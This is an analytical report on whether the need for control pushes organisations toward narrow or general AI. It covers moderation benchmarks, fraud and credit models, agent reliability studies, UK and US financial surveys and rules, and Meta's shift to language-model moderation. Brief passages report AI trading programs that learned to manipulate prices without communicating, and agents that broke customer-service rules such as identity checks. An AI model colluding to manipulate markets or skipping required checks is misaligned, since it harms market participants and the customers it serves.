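Accuracy is a poor guide here because it doesn't show whether a system flags too much or too little. In *MoMoE* (2025), 82% of the comments that GPT-4o flagged did break community rules, but it found only 38% of the rule-breaking comments. Groups of small fine-tuned models found between 66% and 81%, though small models of this kind tend to flag too much. General models also differed widely in *Safety-Flag* (2026), where GPT-5.4-mini missed nearly a fifth of harmful content and the older Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything. Flagging too much might suit a platform whose staff review each flag better than one that deletes flagged posts automatically.

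*BELLS-O* (2026) tested systems that check chatbot replies, using 100 harmful examples in each of 11 categories. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter language model built for this job, caught between 85% and 100% of the examples, depending on the category, at its strict setting. GPT-5.2 caught between 64% and nearly 100%, and OpenAI's moderation tool between 38% and 95%. These figures alone can't rank the systems, because a system that flagged every reply would score 100%.

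OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models fall between a classifier and a chatbot. They read a written policy along with the content, reason about it, and return a label. OpenAI specialised them from general models by training its open-weight gpt-oss models further for this purpose. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI model of the same type, and with GPT-5. On the internal test, a model got credit for an item only if it labelled it correctly under every policy supplied.

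| Model | Internal test | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat, messages to a chatbot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The extra training raised the score on the internal test by about 14 points, which put a fairly small model slightly ahead of GPT-5. On ToxicChat, the model scored slightly below GPT-5. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the time for more complex risks. The report contains no scores for such classifiers, so the size of their lead is unknown. Because the reasoning models are slow and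 expensive, OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select the content that Safety Reasoner assesses. Coinbase's researchers described a similar arrangement for fraud.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the policy-reading design when harms are new or changing, the subject is too subtle for small classifiers, developers have too few examples, or a good, explained label matters more than speed. The first case is an argument about control, because a platform that changes its rules can rewrite the policy the same day, whereas a classifier needs new labels and new training. But rewriting helps only if the model follows the new text, and Šuppa and Kopčan cite evidence that Jev sometimes follows a category's name even when the definition attached to it differs. A platform would have to test each rewrite against examples, which brings back some of the labelling it hoped to avoid.

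Narrow systems can also fail badly just outside their task. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three ready-made moderation systems on harmful replies by therapists. ShieldGemma caught 3% of them, OpenAI's moderation tool 9% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, which also accounts for false alarms, was 51%, about the same as guessing. A language model fine-tuned on therapy conversations caught 51% of the harmful replies, with a balanced accuracy of 58%, which is better but still low. Moderating therapy conversations differs from moderating a social network, because a therapist's harmful reply may contain nothing that would break the network's rules.

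### Fraud and credit risk from tables

Narrow systems have held their advantage longest in predicting from tables of numbers. The usual method is gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the ones before. In *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), such a model took about a minute to train on an ordinary laptop and scored a payment in 3.3 to 4.5 millionths of a second. A language model takes about a second per payment, which is more than 200,000 times as long.

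On the Coinbase payments, language models needed the customer's history to match boosted trees, and the history mattered most for established customers. For customers with at least three earlier payments, Tan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's precision was 21 points higher than the original classifier's and 9 points higher than the retrained one's. But changing the language model could greatly change the system's behaviour. When given only the current payment, Sonnet 4.6 blocked 2.2% of payments and GPT-5.4 blocked 10.3%.

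Results for credit default are similar, on a smaller scale. In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 5 a dozen examples, then asked it to predict which of 2,000 credit-card customers would default. The conventional models learned from 24,000 customers. The researchers compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing scores 0.5. Sonnet 5 scored 0.72, while a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a boosting method both scored 0.79.

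Sonnet 5 caught 47% of the defaulters, while the forest caught 37%. Most of that difference probably comes from the models' thresholds for flagging a customer, since Sonnet 5 flagged about 20% of customers and the forest 12%. When Datta and Prahallad weighted defaulters more heavily in the forest, its F1 rose to 0.54 on the full set of 6,000 test customers, slightly above the best language-model result on the smaller set. Sonnet 5's AUC rose to 0.78 when it was given the forest's prediction, but the forest did not improve when given Sonnet 5's.

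Models pretrained on tables are the more serious challenge to boosted trees. TabPFN-3 and similar models learn how columns of data tend to relate to an outcome from a huge number of mostly artificial tables. A bank can then give the model a table of its past borrowers, and the model predicts outcomes for new ones without further training. Such a model can work with tables on any subject but not with other kinds of data, so it is more general than a fraud classifier and much less general than a chatbot.

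In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree methods, scored 0.750 even though the researchers had tuned it to each dataset. The lead was larger where data were scarce. TabPFN-3 scored 0.700 against CatBoost's 0.677 with 750 borrowers, and 0.763 against 0.754 with 30,000. Its performance also declined less as defaults became rarer. This is the clearest case in the three families of a more general model beating narrow ones at the task they were tuned for, without any extra training on that task.

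But TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. In a portfolio of 10,000 loans, that would mean 142 more defaults than the bank expected. For logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, the average error was 0.08 points, or 8 loans. Underprediction hardly matters to a bank that only ranks applicants, but it matters a great deal to one deciding how much money to hold against losses. CatBoost predicted too many defaults on average, by 1.27 points, but too few on some datasets. Banks routinely correct such errors in a separate step, and a bias that is always in the same direction should be easier to correct. Baesens and colleagues leave open whether the correction would remain stable over time and with few defaults.

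Validation also differs. A bank that trains a classifier on its own records has one model to validate, but a bank that uses TabPFN-3 has to validate the pretrained model, the table of past borrowers supplied to it, and the combination of the two. A new version of the model or the table can change the predictions even if the bank redevelops nothing.

### Repeated runs, reworded requests and faults

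The scores so far all come from labelling tasks, and an average score leaves out more when the system being tested is an AI agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction, made software tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats.

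The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and the overall score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 on it. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five runs also scores 1, because its outcome is the same every time.

Reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's confidence matches its results, rose only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and very small on the general-assistant tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Surprisingly, most coped well with failing tools, but many had trouble when someone reworded the instruction. Recent models were better at estimating how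 often they would succeed overall, but on the general-assistant tasks they were no better at telling which attempts had failed, and some of the newest were worse. The newest models broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Weaker models may also fail some tasks every time, which raises their consistency score. All the models in the study, even the smaller ones, were general-purpose, so the results show that general agents are inconsistent but not that a narrow alternative would do better. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) separates repetition, rewording and faults in much the same way, and warns that an agent can be consistent under ideal conditions but brittle when the wording changes.

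Inconsistency is a smaller problem for plain classification. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent identical requests to Jev twice, 173 of 6,324 labels (2.7%) changed, and Jev had reported low confidence in almost all of them. An organisation could send low-confidence cases to a person. Valdes Gonzalez also values being able to rerun old cases and roll back changes, and a fixed copy of either a narrow or a general model allows both.

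### More accurate but harder to warrant

Suppose an airline receives ten equally common kinds of customer request. A general agent handles each kind correctly 95% of the time, and its failures are random. A narrower system always handles nine kinds correctly and always fails at the tenth. The general agent is more accurate, at 95% against 90%, but less consistent, with a consistency score of (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81 against 1.

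The airline wants to warrant that no more than 1% of automated requests go wrong. Testing quickly shows that the narrower system does badly on the tenth kind of request, so the airline sends those requests to its staff. By the 3/*n* rule, about 300 tests without a failure for each of the other nine kinds, or 2,700 tests, would support the 1% limit for 90% of the airline's requests. Testing can't support that limit for the general agent, because 5% of its attempts fail and any attempt could be one of them. More tests would only give a more precise estimate of the 5%.

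The airline could still use the general agent if the agent could tell which of its attempts had failed, but Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability was among those improving unevenly. It could also run the agent three times and take the majority answer, which would cut the error rate to about 0.7% if the errors were independent. But the airline would have to show that they were independent, pay for three runs, and compare the answers before any of them took effect, which is awkward when the action is a refund. The example also favours the narrower system by assuming that its failures are easy to recognise in advance, unlike a fraud classifier's misses.

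### Correction, stopping and choice

Two systems with the same score can differ a lot in how easily people can correct them. Tan and colleagues' self-hosted Qwen model roughly matched their commercial system at detecting fraud, but the team would have to retrain and redeploy it to teach it a new fraud pattern, instead of adding a rule. A benchmark for correction would have to measure how long a fix takes and how many other decisions it changes. These comparisons also don't test whether a system stops when told to. Rabanser and colleagues check whether agents follow four customer-service rules, none of which concerns an order to stop halfway through a task.

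Test scores also don't show what organisations buy. Boosted trees have generally predicted defaults better than logistic regression for years, yet Baesens and colleagues still describe logistic regression as an important reference model for regulators and the industry. Their benchmark can measure how much accuracy a bank loses by keeping logistic regression, but it can't show whether the bank keeps it for control, cost or habit.

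## Finance: what surveys and bank rules show

Banks, insurers and investment firms answer to regulators for the models they use, so if a need for control leads organisations to narrow AI, finance is one of the most likely places to see it. The most recent evidence is the fourth survey of AI in UK finance, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October 2026. Firms reported using generative AI very widely but rarely letting AI agents act alone.

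### Who answered

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), only 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which had the detailed questions about AI agents. Firms described their own systems, and the regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms, not the whole sector.

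Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that ten firms had 43% of all the AI systems, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. A percentage of *systems* therefore depends heavily on a few firms, while a percentage of *firms* counts a small insurer and a global bank equally.

### Generative AI alongside narrow systems

Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, made up 56% of the reported systems. Most generative AI in business runs on general-purpose models, so these firms don't generally avoid them.

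The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that foundation models made up 17% of AI uses. Gradient-boosted trees were the most common type of model, at 32%.

The general share rose from 17% to 56% in two years, but the two figures are not directly comparable. One counts foundation models and the other counts generative AI, and these categories overlap without being identical. The earlier survey had 118 respondents, and the two surveys did not cover exactly the same firms. Firms may also count systems differently. One bank could report a chatbot for all its staff as a single system, and another could list it once for each department. Much of the rise is probably real because it is so large, but the two figures do not give a reliable growth rate.

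The number of narrow systems probably grew, so the figures also don't show that general models are replacing them. The share of systems that firms rated as high-materiality, meaning most important to the firm or its customers, fell from 16% to about 7%. Yet Wraight reports that the number of such systems rose, which is possible only if the total number of reported systems more than doubled. The 44% of systems that weren't generative in 2026 would then outnumber the 83% that weren't foundation models in 2024. However, more firms responded, so the number of narrow systems per firm may have fallen.

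### Which models do the most important work

The share of high-materiality systems that are generative would be the most useful test of the claim. If firms choose narrow systems where control matters most, this share should be well below the 56% for all systems.

In the 2024 survey, firms rated 12% of their foundation-model uses as high-materiality, compared with 16% of all AI uses. Foundation models were 17% of all uses, so they made up about 13% of the high-materiality ones. That share would have been 17% if firms had ignored materiality when choosing models. Firms therefore had a small preference for other models in important work.

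Even this small preference may have little to do with control. Foundation models were most common in legal departments (29% of uses) and human resources (28%), where much of the work involves text. High-materiality uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, where many decisions rely on tables of numbers. Language models have generally been worse than boosted trees at predicting from tables, so a firm that cared only about accuracy might have made the same choices.

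Neither DIGIT nor Wraight gives the generative share of high-materiality systems for 2026, and the overall figures aren't enough to calculate it. Only 7% of systems were high-materiality, so all of them could be generative, or none. In 2024, a foundation model was about 0.7 times as likely as another model to have a high rating. If the same were true of generative systems in 2026, they would make up about 48% of high-materiality systems. A share far below that would suggest that firms have kept narrow systems for their most important work while general models spread elsewhere. A share near 56% would be strong evidence against the claim.

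The high-materiality share of systems fell from 16% to 7%, which shows that firms added AI mostly in less important work. Operations and IT grew from about 22% of systems to 31%, and no other area had more than 11%. A firm that wanted control would start with less important work, but so would one that tries new technology where mistakes do little harm.

### What firms let agents do

The demand for control is easiest to see in how firms use agents. Of the firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year. DIGIT reports how much freedom these firms gave their agents.

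| Level of autonomy | Share of firms | Example of what an agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | 80% | Collect a customer's records and suggest a decision |
| Action within set rules | 46% | Close fraud alerts that meet fixed conditions |
| Approval needed for certain actions | 22% | Handle a complaint, but ask before paying compensation |
| Broad autonomy | 2% | Start and finish tasks with little human involvement |

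A firm could report several levels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The 2% in the last row represents about two firms.

Firms mostly used agents for office work and writing software. Only 16% used them to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% either did so or planned to in the coming year. At most 9% used or planned to use agents to place trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

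These limits restrict autonomy, and an agent that may only suggest a decision usually runs on the same general-purpose model as one that carries it out. So most firms seem to have kept the general model and restricted its permissions, as a bank worried about control could be expected to do. This supports the weaker claim that demand for control shapes how firms deploy general models.

Some evidence suggests that firms let narrow systems make more decisions than general ones. In the 2024 survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Foundation models made up only 17% of uses, so at least 38% of all uses were other kinds of model making some decisions automatically. For example, a bank might let a credit model approve small loans automatically but not let an agent do so. The comparison is rough, though, because "some" automated decision-making could mean very little, and firms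 described only 2% of uses as fully autonomous. That figure is separate from the 2% of firms that had broadly autonomous agents in 2026.

### Who decides on trades

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. These firms have the money and staff to build almost any system, so the limit probably isn't due to cost or lack of skill.

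The limit also doesn't cover all automation, since trading firms have used programs to place orders for decades, often far too fast for a person to approve each one. If a firm lets such a program trade but bars a language-model agent from trading, it is giving the more predictable system more freedom, as we would expect if demand for controllability favors narrow AI. But trading programs are also much faster and cheaper to run, which could also explain the choice, and the firm could still use a general model to research trades that a person decides on.

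Regulators' concerns about trading only partly favour narrow systems. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the Bank of England's warning that autonomous systems could make markets more volatile if many of them respond to similar information. The Bank was already testing for such herding in April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). If dozens of firms use the same general model, their agents may well sell at the same time. Narrow models would reduce this risk only if firms trained them on different data or for different strategies.

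A narrow system can also behave badly in a market. 凤凰网 mentions a Wharton School simulation in which AI trading programs came to manipulate prices without communicating, just by responding repeatedly to one another's trades. A program that only trades could take part in this. Even thorough testing of each program on its own might find nothing wrong, since the problem arises only when they interact.

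The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. This difficulty gives firms a reason to limit what agents may do, but it is much less clear that it gives them a reason to avoid general models for other work.

### Buying systems that firms don't fully understand

Firms increasingly get their most important AI systems from suppliers, though they would presumably keep them in-house if they put control above all else. Suppliers provided 53% of high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024, and 39% of systems overall. Only 24% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI they got from suppliers, compared with 77% for the AI they built themselves. Wraight reports that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts instead.

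The supplied systems may be narrow. In 2024, suppliers provided 64% of the AI used in risk and compliance, where firms buy a lot of specialised software for jobs such as screening payments for money laundering. A bank can know very little about how this software works. The 24% is a share of firms, so it doesn't measure the share of supplied systems that firms understand well, and a firm may study its most important purchases closely.

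The supplier figures suggest that firms will give up some control to get a better or cheaper system, even though they know about the drawbacks. When asked about constraints on using suppliers' AI, 40% of firms named security and resilience and 34% named limited transparency. Similarly, 40% rated dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to rate it that way within one to three years.

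Firms are also more likely to have written AI policies than to check their systems regularly. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms that completed the full questionnaire had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported continuous monitoring and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. A survey that asked firms only whether they valued control would therefore exaggerate how much work they were willing to do to maintain it.

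### Credit and fraud models around the world

The UK surveys count systems across whole firms. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives more detail on particular uses. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the centre surveyed 352 financial firms, of which 203 were fintechs (young technology-based companies) and 149 were traditional institutions.

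Counting pilots, 57% of firms used AI for fraud detection and 54% for credit-risk modelling. Roughly half of these firms had fully deployed the systems. The Cambridge researchers name both tasks as common applications of classical machine learning, which includes logistic regression and boosted trees. But they don't break down the tasks by type of model, so some of the 57% may be using a language model to review fraud alerts.

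Across all tasks, 75% of firms used classical machine learning and 71% used generative AI, so at least 46% must have used both. Many firms evidently don't treat the two as alternatives.

Classical methods were about as common among fintechs (76%) as among traditional institutions (73%). Fintechs have fewer old systems to protect, so this suggests that firms don't use these methods mainly out of habit and still find them useful when they start from scratch. The comparison is rough because the figures show only whether a firm used a method at all, not how heavily it relied on it.

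In the same comparison, traditional institutions were slightly more likely than fintechs to use generative AI (75% against 69%) but less likely to use agents (45% against 57%). Traditional institutions plausibly need more control, given their size and regulation. If so, they seem to get it by limiting autonomy rather than by avoiding general models. Alternatively, they may be slower to adopt agents because agents are difficult to connect to old software.

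Cost seems to push firms toward general models at first. Among firms that used generative AI, 46% spent more than $100,000 a year on AI, compared with over 70% of firms that used specialist methods such as reinforcement learning. The Cambridge researchers report that many firms run cheap experiments with generative AI, while fewer use classical and specialist methods, but in more depth. A small lender can start using a language model within days, but it needs data and specialists to build its own credit model.

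In the same report's survey of 146 AI vendors, 28% of those with finance-specific products offered full autonomy (17 of 60), against 22% of the more general vendors (18 of 83), a difference that could easily be chance. Including products that act alone while a person watches and can step in raises the figures to 60% and 44%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The Cambridge researchers suggest that finance-specific products have enough rules and risk limits built in for customers to trust them with well-defined tasks, such as sorting alerts about suspicious payments.

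This fits the idea that a fixed task makes a system easier to trust. But a product made for finance may still run on a general-purpose model, and 63% of financial firms used workflows built on other companies' foundation models. A system may get the extra autonomy because its task is fixed, regardless of which model it runs on.

Financial firms also worry more about reliability and human oversight than about explainability. Of these firms, 70% listed unreliable output, such as invented facts, among the main risks, and 55% listed loss of human oversight. Only 37% worried about being unable to explain a model, although 79% of regulators called explainability critical or important. Firms that care more about oversight than explanation have little reason to choose a simple model over a complex one that a person checks.

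Participation was voluntary, small firms made up a large part of the sample, and respondents may have championed their firm's AI. All of this could inflate the adoption figures, especially for new technology.

### How US regulators ask banks to check models

Regulators can make narrow or general AI easier or harder for banks to use. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance in 2011 on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that people misuse it. On 17 April 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with a new version, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC published with Bulletin 2026-13.

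Both versions centre on validation, in which someone sufficiently independent of a model's developers challenges the model. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the reviewer would first examine its conceptual soundness, such as whether the method and data suit the loans. The next step is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with events. If the model predicted that 3% of a group would default and 5% did, the bank has to find out why. The bank also monitors the model during use, because borrowers and the economy change.

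A narrow credit model suits this procedure because the bank can inspect its training data and each borrower eventually repays or defaults. The reviewer usually can't see a rented language model's training data, and outcomes analysis works only if the bank asks the model for something it can later check, such as a probability of default.

The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. Banks were also expected to get evidence from suppliers about how they had developed their models, validate those models independently, and plan for losing the supplier.

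The 2026 version has no fixed schedule and sets lighter expectations for suppliers' models. Banks are to match their effort to a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and on how much business it affects. For an immaterial model, listing it and watching whether it becomes more important may be enough. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say a bank won't face criticism merely for departing from it.

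### Why the revision leaves out generative AI

The new guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies seem to be avoiding detailed advice that might soon be out of date. They plan to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

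The guidance's definition of a model may also partly explain the exclusion. It covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, whereas a language model often produces prose. But this can't be the whole reason, because the guidance excludes language models even when a bank restricts them to producing a number. If a boosted-tree model and a language model both estimate the same borrower's chance of default, the guidance covers only the boosted-tree model.

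The guidance's scope also doesn't exactly match the division between narrow and general AI. The guidance still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it probably covers TabPFN-3, the pretrained model that beat boosted trees at predicting loan defaults. Yet TabPFN-3 can make predictions from tables on any subject.

The guidance excludes generative AI, but banks' use of it is still subject to supervision. Sullivan & Cromwell explain that banks should use their broader risk management to decide what controls generative AI needs, and that regulators can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says bankers are left to sort out many AI problems on their own, especially those involving agents.

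### Does the exclusion protect narrow models?

One could argue that demand for controllability pushes banks toward narrow AI. A bank that uses a conventional credit model knows what evidence a supervisor will expect, and its staff have produced such evidence for years. If it switches to a language model, it has to devise a new procedure that the supervisor may not accept. For a decision that affects billions of dollars in loans, a cautious bank may keep the conventional model even if the language model is equally accurate. The revision makes conventional models cheaper to validate, which slightly strengthens this effect.

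Banks have only a weak incentive to choose general models over narrow ones to avoid paperwork. Detailed validation guidance now applies to narrow models but not to language models, so a bank in a hurry might prefer a language model. But the guidance is not enforceable, so a bank gains little by avoiding it. Supervisors also do not ignore models outside the guidance, and a bank remains responsible for any losses its language model causes.

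Evidence from before the revision also counts against the second argument. In the Cambridge survey, which closed in January 2026, 75% of traditional institutions worldwide already used generative AI. Banks evidently didn't need an exemption to adopt general models. But most of the surveyed firms were outside the United States, so the survey can't show how American banks responded to the old guidance.

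British experience also suggests that the protection for narrow models is limited, because uncertainty about the rules has not kept general models out of firms' core processes. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* reports that firms have asked regulators to explain how principles on model risk and explainability apply to generative AI. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents named applying model-risk principles to suppliers' models as a governance difficulty, making it the most common one, yet more than half of reported systems were generative. *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that firms' usual validation methods were under strain because generative and agentic systems were moving into core processes.

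The first argument is still the more convincing one, but only for models that produce important estimates, such as expected losses on loans. For these, a bank already has a validated narrow model that its supervisor knows how to assess. For drafting, coding and searching documents, banks usually have no narrow model already in place. Records of which models American banks used for lending decisions before and after April 2026 would test this. If the first argument is right, banks should have adopted generative models quickly for office work but hardly at all for those estimates, even where generative models matched the older models' accuracy.

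Any such protection would come from a demand for control, because the bank would be choosing the model it can show to be sound. But it would depend on regulators leaving open how to validate generative AI. Once they publish a procedure that a general model can pass when restricted to a fixed task, a cautious bank will have one less reason to keep the narrow model.

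## Content moderation: classifiers, language models and human reviewers

Banks can compare a credit model's predictions with what borrowers later do. Social media platforms have no later outcome to check their moderation decisions against, because whether a post counts as harassment depends on how people read the rule. Platforms also make far more decisions than banks. In 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved much of its moderation from people to language models, so it is a useful test of whether a company that has to police billions of posts prefers narrow AI.

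### How a post moves through moderation

When someone uploads a picture, the platform first compares it with material that people have already identified, such as images of child sexual abuse. Software reduces the picture to a short fingerprint and checks it against a list. The fingerprint stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, unlike a SHA-256 hash, which changes completely if a single pixel changes. Matching is about as narrow as a system can be. It can't recognise anything new, but people share the same images again and again. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material more than 2.6 million reports, of which over 2 million concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

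Next, classifiers score new posts. Speed matters most here because users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Even 100 billion a quarter would be about 13,000 a second. The platform typically removes the posts with the highest scores, leaves up those with low scores, and sends the rest for review.

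A platform can't simply delete everything its classifier flags, because most of the flagged posts may be within the rules. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million break a rule. The classifier catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 9,990 posts. Only about 8% of the flagged posts break the rule. But the classifier has cut the number that need a closer look from a million to about 11,000, so the platform can use a much slower and more expensive method for those.

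A person used to do that job, but a language model can now do it too. A delay of a second hardly matters for a post that would otherwise wait for a human reviewer. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner does this job.

The last stage is appeal, where the fewest posts should get the most careful review. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This rule limits the autonomy of simple classifiers and language models alike.

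Price alone may not be reason enough for platforms to keep classifiers at the second stage. Asking GPT-6 Luna one question about each of 100 billion short English posts would cost roughly $2 million to $5 million. The real bill would be many times higher, because a platform has dozens of rules and many posts contain images or video. Even so, a company of Meta's size could probably afford to screen much of its text this way. Speed is a harder problem to solve with money, especially for live video. Neither of these reasons for keeping classifiers has much to do with control.

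### Meta's shift from people to language models

Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta had used AI for years to detect spam and abuse while also paying people from contractors such as Accenture to review posts. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, one of Meta's first uses of language models in moderation was to take posts out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule. This was a cautious use because a mistake could leave a harmful post online but couldn't delete a harmless one.

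In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, once the new systems consistently outperformed its current methods, and rely less on outside contractors. Three months later, the *Financial Times* reported that language models had replaced about half of human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

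Summaries of that report differ on when Meta reached the halfway point. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) gives 2026. The later date is more likely because in December 2025 Meta was still describing tests and a multi-year transition, and in March 2026 it said it was only beginning to deploy the newer systems.

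The 90% target applies to review requests for certain content types, not to staff, as heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) also reports. Meta could automate 90% of reviews of scam ads and still need most of the people who review harassment. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) overstates the target by treating it as covering nearly all decisions about posts and ads. Replacing half of human review requests also doesn't mean that language models make half of all moderation decisions, because matching and classifiers settle many cases before anyone requests a review.

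### What Meta's tests compare

In Meta's tests since March, the language models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Without the reviewers' error rate, an outsider can't tell whether the models reduced errors from 10% of decisions to 8.7% or from 2% to 1.74%.

Meta had earlier reported some much larger improvements. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a system that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as people did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. If the average improvement is only 13%, the models probably improved far less on other kinds of content and may do worse than people on some.

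These tests compare language models with people, so they can't show whether a narrow classifier trained on the same human decisions would have done as well, which is what matters for the choice between narrow and general AI. In laboratory comparisons, models trained on the task have usually beaten general models given only instructions. Meta has mentioned one test that included its existing automation, in which the newest language models beat both the automated systems and the human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. But Meta gave no figures, and general knowledge is unusually helpful for this task, such as knowing who is famous and what they would plausibly post.

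Meta's language models are partly specialised. According to heise, their training included reviewers' past decisions on appeals. MediaPost's *Meta* (2026) reports that in October the company was also using a language model trained to spot ads that look harmless but covertly direct people to illegal content. These are restricted general models, and Meta seems to be adapting general models instead of building more narrow ones from scratch for the cases its older systems handled badly.

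Results from live use are encouraging but hard to interpret. On Facebook, nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of content views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. In the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement, so the models apparently caught posts that its classifiers and reviewers had missed. However, Meta had announced in March that it would use AI to measure how common violations were, starting with its next reports. It had also attributed an earlier rise in nudity largely to changes in how it trained and organised reviewers. Some of the fall could therefore come from changes in how Meta measures violations.

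Meta also publishes its precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, it was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% and 92%. The spread of language models evidently didn't make removals much less accurate overall, but precision doesn't reflect what a platform leaves up. Social Media Today objected to Meta's earlier claims of progress, arguing that a company removing far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. Precision can also rise if a platform removes only the obvious cases.

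### Wrongful removals and thin oversight

Some Meta employees think the company is moving too fast. One told the *Financial Times* that the models still remove harmless posts or hide them from other users, and that there isn't enough oversight for such a rapid rollout. According to heise, staff also consider the performance measures inadequate, which Meta disputes.

Appeals are supposed to catch these mistakes. Meta promised in March that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that wrongly banned users could often appeal only to AI. Both could be true if a model handles the first appeal and a person sees only the cases that go further, but the promise would then do little for many users.

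Meta also has fewer people to do the checking. APC, a network that campaigns on internet rights, reports in *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that Meta's 8,000 job cuts in May included platform safety staff. APC fears that the harm will be worst in countries where Meta's moderation was already weak and where online abuse has led to persecution offline.

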